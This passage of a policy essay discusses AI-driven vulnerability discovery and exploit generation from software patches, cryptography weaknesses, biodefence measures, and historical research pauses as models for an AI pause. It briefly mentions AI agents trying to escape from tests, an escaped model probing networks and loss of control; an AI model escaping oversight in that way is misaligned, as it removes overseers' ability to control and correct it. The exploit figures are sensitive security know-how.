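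A critic at the security company VulnCheck argues in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the programme has overwhelmed maintainers with unimpressive findings. He reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner, rated 6 as minor and had 9 still to assess. He also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The curl result is a concern because every false report takes a volunteer's time. The low number of attacks is weaker evidence, since the programme aims to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

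In March, seven technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort and fix reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security (TNW, 2026). AI can write many of the fixes, but its fixes sometimes introduce new flaws, so people who can check them are still the scarcest resource. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that some programmes that paid people to report flaws have closed because they couldn't handle the backlog.

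### Why publishing a fix starts a race

Once a software fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw and attack everyone who hasn't updated. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI speeds up turning software fixes into attacks. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. It turned 8 of them into working attacks, the first in under an hour. Firefox's developers had made these fixes public a median of 19 days before users received them. The model also produced 8 working attacks from 21 fixes for Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000.

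Suppose a company installs a fix on day 43. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack, the company is exposed for 13 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 42 days, more than three times as long, though it installs the fix just as quickly. A real attack also requires finding victims, reaching their computers and avoiding detection.

Xiao and colleagues published their results in June, when few people outside Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore had less than five months after the public warning before anyone could download a model with this skill.

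Firefox is an easy case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and its developers have moved from monthly to roughly weekly releases. Factory controllers and medical devices are much harder to protect because many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer.

Repairing software faster can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), while a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had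 found. An organisation that skips testing to save a week may cause the disruption it was trying to prevent. It can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo the change.

### Replacing encryption before someone breaks it

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, with the help of unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw no immediate threat, and confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

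Defenders are unusually lucky here because the replacement already exists. In 2024, the United States published its first standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say the weaknesses don't affect these standards, and both now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. Switching would be worth doing for protection against quantum computers even if AI had found nothing, which makes it a low-regret measure.

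The switch is still slow and expensive. In 2022, the White House set a goal of moving federal systems to the new methods by 2035, and in 2024 it estimated the cost at about $7.1 billion. Engineers have to find every place where a system uses the old methods, including in devices that are hard to update. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and may decrypt later.

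The new methods may not last either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Organisations therefore need systems that let them replace an algorithm again without rebuilding everything.

Keeping the findings secret gives people time to switch, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies had already made such findings independently. According to Digg (December 2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both to pause their cryptography research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies.

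### Biological defences

Biology is harder to defend than software. IFP argues that a lack of knowledge, including practical laboratory skill, limits attackers more than it limits defenders, who mostly lack factories, equipment and supplies. AI can provide knowledge much faster than anyone can build a vaccine factory.

How much AI helps beginners make biological weapons is still disputed. The measured effect wasn't significant as of mid-2025, according to IFP, but models have improved on every biology benchmark since. Toner judged in 2025 that researchers could already foresee models that would help beginners make known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun. A two-year buffer would end in 2027. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer match the frontier within a year, which would mean the buffer is already over.

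The table shows the main defences in the United States. IFP gives a cost only for early warning, and the vaccine timing comes from Covid-19. The other costs and lead times are rough estimates.

| Defence | Present state | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Many suppliers screen voluntarily, but IFP wants Congress to require it | Low: software and staff | Months after a law passes |
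| Early warning | Monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients exists but needs broader genetic testing | $80 million a year | One to two years |
| Protective equipment | A national stockpile exists but lacks steady funding | $1.5 billion for 50 million reusable respirators at $30 each | Months to two years |
| Cleaner indoor air | Promising methods still need large trials | High: equipment for each building | Several years |
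| Faster vaccines | Spare factory capacity needs steady funding | High: factories kept ready between pandemics | 11 months from genetic sequence to US authorisation in 2020 |

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the quickest safeguard to put in place, because relatively few companies make DNA to order. Each company would check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. Screening can't stop someone who makes the DNA without a supplier or orders it from a country that doesn't require checks.

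Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. IFP would add *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The system would cost $80 million a year, or about 24 cents per American.

Respirators and clean air work against almost any airborne disease, including new ones. A government has to buy respirators in advance, since every country wants them once a pandemic begins. Air cleaning will take longer. One promising method is *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms, but it needs large trials first, and then millions of building owners have to install it.

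A vaccine comes too late to stop the first wave. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. Better science would shorten only part of that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a key meeting of the regulator's advisers came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. IFP also proposes that the government promise to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, so that companies have a reason to develop them before an outbreak.

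### Can defences spread faster than the danger?

Most of these defences depend on the same hospitals, utilities and government offices that delay the economic gains from AI by changing slowly. Slow adoption can therefore make AI more dangerous, because many of these institutions will take years to adopt a new defence, while criminals can download a model without waiting for approval.

Faster AI progress would make the problem worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology but not people is like slowing people down. If a century of technology arrived in a decade, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If both frontier and open-weight models improved ten times faster, the buffer would shrink from 195 days to less than 20, while the median repair would still take 43. The buffer would equal the median repair time at only four and a half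 times the current rate of progress.

Arguably, governments don't have to protect everything at once. Fixing one widely used piece of code can protect thousands of organisations if they install the update. Project Glasswing follows this idea, and IFP proposes extending it by giving AI security tools and free compute to people who defend critical infrastructure. IFP also proposes strengthening security at companies that hold many other firms' passwords or manage their networks, because attackers who break into one can reach thousands of victims.

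This is probably the best use of a short buffer, but 200 organisations are a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic thinks will need advanced tools. A town may depend heavily on a water plant that matters little to the country. Attackers who can't get into the best-defended systems may also turn to hospitals that weren't on the list.

The more lasting repairs also take much longer than six months. IFP's main programme for patching critical software would run for three years, during which AI's hacking ability would double seven times, by IFP's estimate of one doubling about every five months. IFP also wants AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors, before 2030. This would remove whole classes of flaws, including ones no model has found yet. Governments therefore need to start such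 work several buffers before it is needed and use each short buffer for the most urgent repairs.

### Which dangers does resilience hardly touch?

An adaptation buffer does not protect against the frontier model itself. Defenders had no early access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Theft can also end a buffer early. IFP warns that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal models from AI companies, and a thief could use a stolen model as soon as it was running. Toner adds that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

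Losing control of AI is the hardest case. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against it, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Good defences would still help at first, since a well-patched network is also harder for an escaped model to enter, and stockpiled respirators protect people regardless of who released the pathogen. But a model better than the defenders at finding weaknesses could keep looking for new ones, and people might get no chance to learn from their first serious mistake.

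Backups and vaccines also do nothing to prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, or to stop a company from gaining enormous power by keeping its best models to itself. In both cases, most people could lose their say in how the world is run even if every computer and hospital kept working.

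## Has time gained in this way been used well before?

People have had time to prepare for other possible dangers. Biologists have stopped experiments that they feared were dangerous, and in the 1990s governments and companies knew years ahead that the Y2K bug would cause trouble on January 1, 2000. AI developers ignored a call to pause in 2023, so the years since give some idea of what people do without a pause.

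### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making *recombinant DNA*. Nobody knew whether a bacterium altered this way might spread a new disease. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to stop the most worrying experiments. *Trust in Science* describes two types. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the other combined this self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

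Berg and his colleagues also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee during the pause to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international conference early the next year. They admitted that few experiments had measured the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

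The conference took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 scientists came, along with lawyers, doctors and journalists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. They also sorted experiments into classes and recommended a level of containment for each, so most work could resume. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) show in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

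Scientists used the seven months before Asilomar well, though mostly to agree on precautions rather than to find out how dangerous the experiments were. NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, when the feared dangers hadn't appeared. In a 1977 interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said of the moratorium, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but he didn't know whether he would do it again.

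The field was small, and its leaders could organise a halt among themselves before much money was at stake. But Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, the scientists would have had to persuade investors as well, as anyone who wants to pause AI must do now. Bacteria are also easier to contain than AI agents, which can look for flaws in a laboratory's security.

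### Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

In this debate, *gain-of-function* research usually means research that makes a virus more infectious or more deadly. In 2011, scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The pause lasted a year, and the US health department published rules for funding this research a month after it ended.

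In 2014, government laboratories admitted that they had accidentally shipped live anthrax and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1, and that they had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. That October, the White House paused federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause had no set end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

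Officials and their advisers did use the time. They held two public symposia and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and after 19 months, in May 2016, an expert board made its recommendations. The government then took another 19 months to turn the recommendations into a working review process, so the health department's pause lasted until December 2017.

The new policy was better designed than the old rules. It defined risky research by what an experiment might produce, while the old rules relied on lists of viruses. Researchers also had to show that any pathogen they planned to create was a credible source of a future pandemic, so they couldn't justify making one that would probably never have existed otherwise.

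But in seven years, the health department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. People who had helped write the policy were surprised by how few there were. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition, or the review process missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

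People also disagreed about what "gain-of-function" meant. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and decided that neither the pause nor the review process applied to it. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, using the term for any work that made a virus more harmful. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, insisted that it wasn't, using the term only for work that required the review.

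The government rewrote the policy in 2024 and replaced it in July 2026. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and creates an independent review body, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some experts fear the ban will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Almost twelve years after the pause began, people still disagree about which experiments are worth the risk.

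A government that limited "capability research" in AI could expect similar arguments over definitions. It would also have less power to enforce a pause. The White House could stop the virus research it paid for, but AI companies mostly spend their own money. Even in biology, the 2024 policy didn't cover privately funded work, and Epstein notes that covering it would take new regulations or a new law.

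Such a slow process could also be useless for AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who ignored a pause and had a tenth of the leader's compute would draw level after

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

Officials took 38 months to deal with gain-of-function research, which would be almost a year too long during an AI pause. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, giving officials more time, but automated AI R&D could speed up that improvement and leave them less.

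### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of each year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the new year as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, but most governments and companies took it seriously only in the late 1990s. In February 1998, 23 months before the deadline, President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American response. The council set up more than 20 industry groups to share solutions, and Congress limited the liability of companies that disclosed problems in good faith. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion.

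Very little went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while. The committee concluded that the effort had been necessary.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K problem was wasted, because those who did little came to no harm. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared. He argues that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke. They had evidence for this in advance. A leading consultancy had predicted that about 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, but there were no reports of critical systems failing that year.

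Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared were protected by everyone else's work. The Conversation points out that software companies sent their fixes all over the world, and the Senate committee adds that countries that started late could use tools and methods the Americans had already developed. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's work on the problem, wrote in a column reprinted by Gulf Times that the effort had prevented tens of thousands of failures. He also describes a medical program that did fail, so women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

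Quiggin answers that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. This is a good argument against much of the later spending, but somebody had to write the fixes before others could copy them. The two sides may also have different systems in mind. There was good reason to test the software of a pension agency that pays millions of people, but not to check an office's microwave ovens.

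Better testing would have saved money. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the prediction to 0.001 percent. A company with 100,000 such chips would have gone from expecting at least 2,000 failures to expecting one. If engineers had tested a good sample a year earlier, they could have concentrated on the software that needed repair.

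Nobody has properly evaluated the spending since. A House subcommittee decided that the federal share was justified partly because private companies had also spent heavily, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000). But Quiggin explains that companies might have spent too much as well, because a manager who advised waiting would get little credit for being right and a lot of blame if something failed. One expert told Slate that 80 to 90 percent of the money was well directed, but this was only his estimate. Writing 25 years after the event, Quiggin doubts in *Y2K* that anyone will ever settle the question.

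Some of the work was useful whether or not the bug was dangerous. Many organisations made their first complete list of the computer systems they depended on, and some experts told Slate that the preparations helped keep New York's communications running on 11 September 2001.

The year 2000 problem was much easier to prepare for than dangerous AI. Everyone knew the date, nobody gained by leaving the bug in place, and the bug didn't adapt to people's defences. People could also stop worrying once 1 January had passed quietly, whereas a quiet year with AI might mean that the danger is small or that it hasn't arrived yet. The switch to post-quantum cryptography is a closer parallel, since engineers know what to install but not how soon they will need it.

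### AI since the open letter of March 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No leading company paused.

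Some of the work went ahead anyway. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to capabilities in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The letter may have encouraged some of this, but it can't account for all of it, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.

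Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That is a strong argument about experiments on models, but people could have used the time for other things. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists several uses that don't require a powerful model, though he wasn't replying to Amodei. People could prepare society for advanced AI, strengthen the rules that restrain it, or improve how they make collective decisions. Researchers could also have worked on the theory of alignment.

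Six months might not have been enough for much theory, though. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that relying on them would require a very long pause if the problem is hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use a pause to make people more intelligent, so that they could then solve alignment. If that depends on changing biological brains, Carlsmith expects it to take more than a decade, over twenty times as long as the pause in the letter.

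Institutions could have gained more from a short pause. If it had delayed every later model by six months, the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have appeared in January 2027, five months after the European Commission gained its new powers instead of a month before. Britain's institute would have had another six months to build harder tests.

This probably overstates the benefit, because the overhang from the pause would have let companies make up some of the lost time. Governments might also have acted later, because impressive new models did much to get their attention. Amodei is probably right that researchers would have learned little from the models of 2023, but even a few more months might have helped the agencies now trying to catch up.

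### What separates good use from bad?

The table compares the plans at the time each effort began.

| Effort | Task | Deadline | Who was in charge | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Assess hazards and agree on precautions | Conference in early 1975 | Conference organisers and NIH | Review by the conference |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Find "the best solutions" | 60 days | The researchers themselves | Left to the researchers |
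| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Write a new policy | None | The White House | Adoption of the policy |
| Year 2000 problem | Repair or replace computer systems | 1 January 2000 | President's council, in the United States | Not applicable |
| AI open letter, 2023 | Write shared safety rules | At least six months | Nobody | Confidence that risks were manageable |

The recombinant DNA moratorium had all four features and went best. It was also the easiest pause to organise, so its success is weak evidence that the features made the difference. The other cases show more clearly what goes wrong without them. The pause on gain-of-function funding had no deadline and lasted more than three years. The 2023 letter set out a task, but nobody had the authority to make companies stop and do it.

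The condition for resuming needs particular care. The White House required a new policy but no evidence that it worked, so a process that reviewed four projects in seven years met the condition. Officials could have checked a sample of research grants to see whether the process caught the risky ones. An AI company might have to show an outside evaluator that its agents no longer try to escape from tests, instead of just publishing a plan to stop them. Anthropic's current delay has a task and a date, but Amodei himself will decide whether the company has made enough progress to resume.

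People can set deadlines for the work even though nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. For example, a government could require a tested shutdown procedure within three months and secure storage for models within six. If the danger came early, at least some of the work would be finished.

A condition for resuming AI development can also be too strict. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety first, because the world faces other dangers while it waits. Carlsmith would rather have developers meet a standard before each new level of capability than try to solve everything during one long pause. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar when they let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones.
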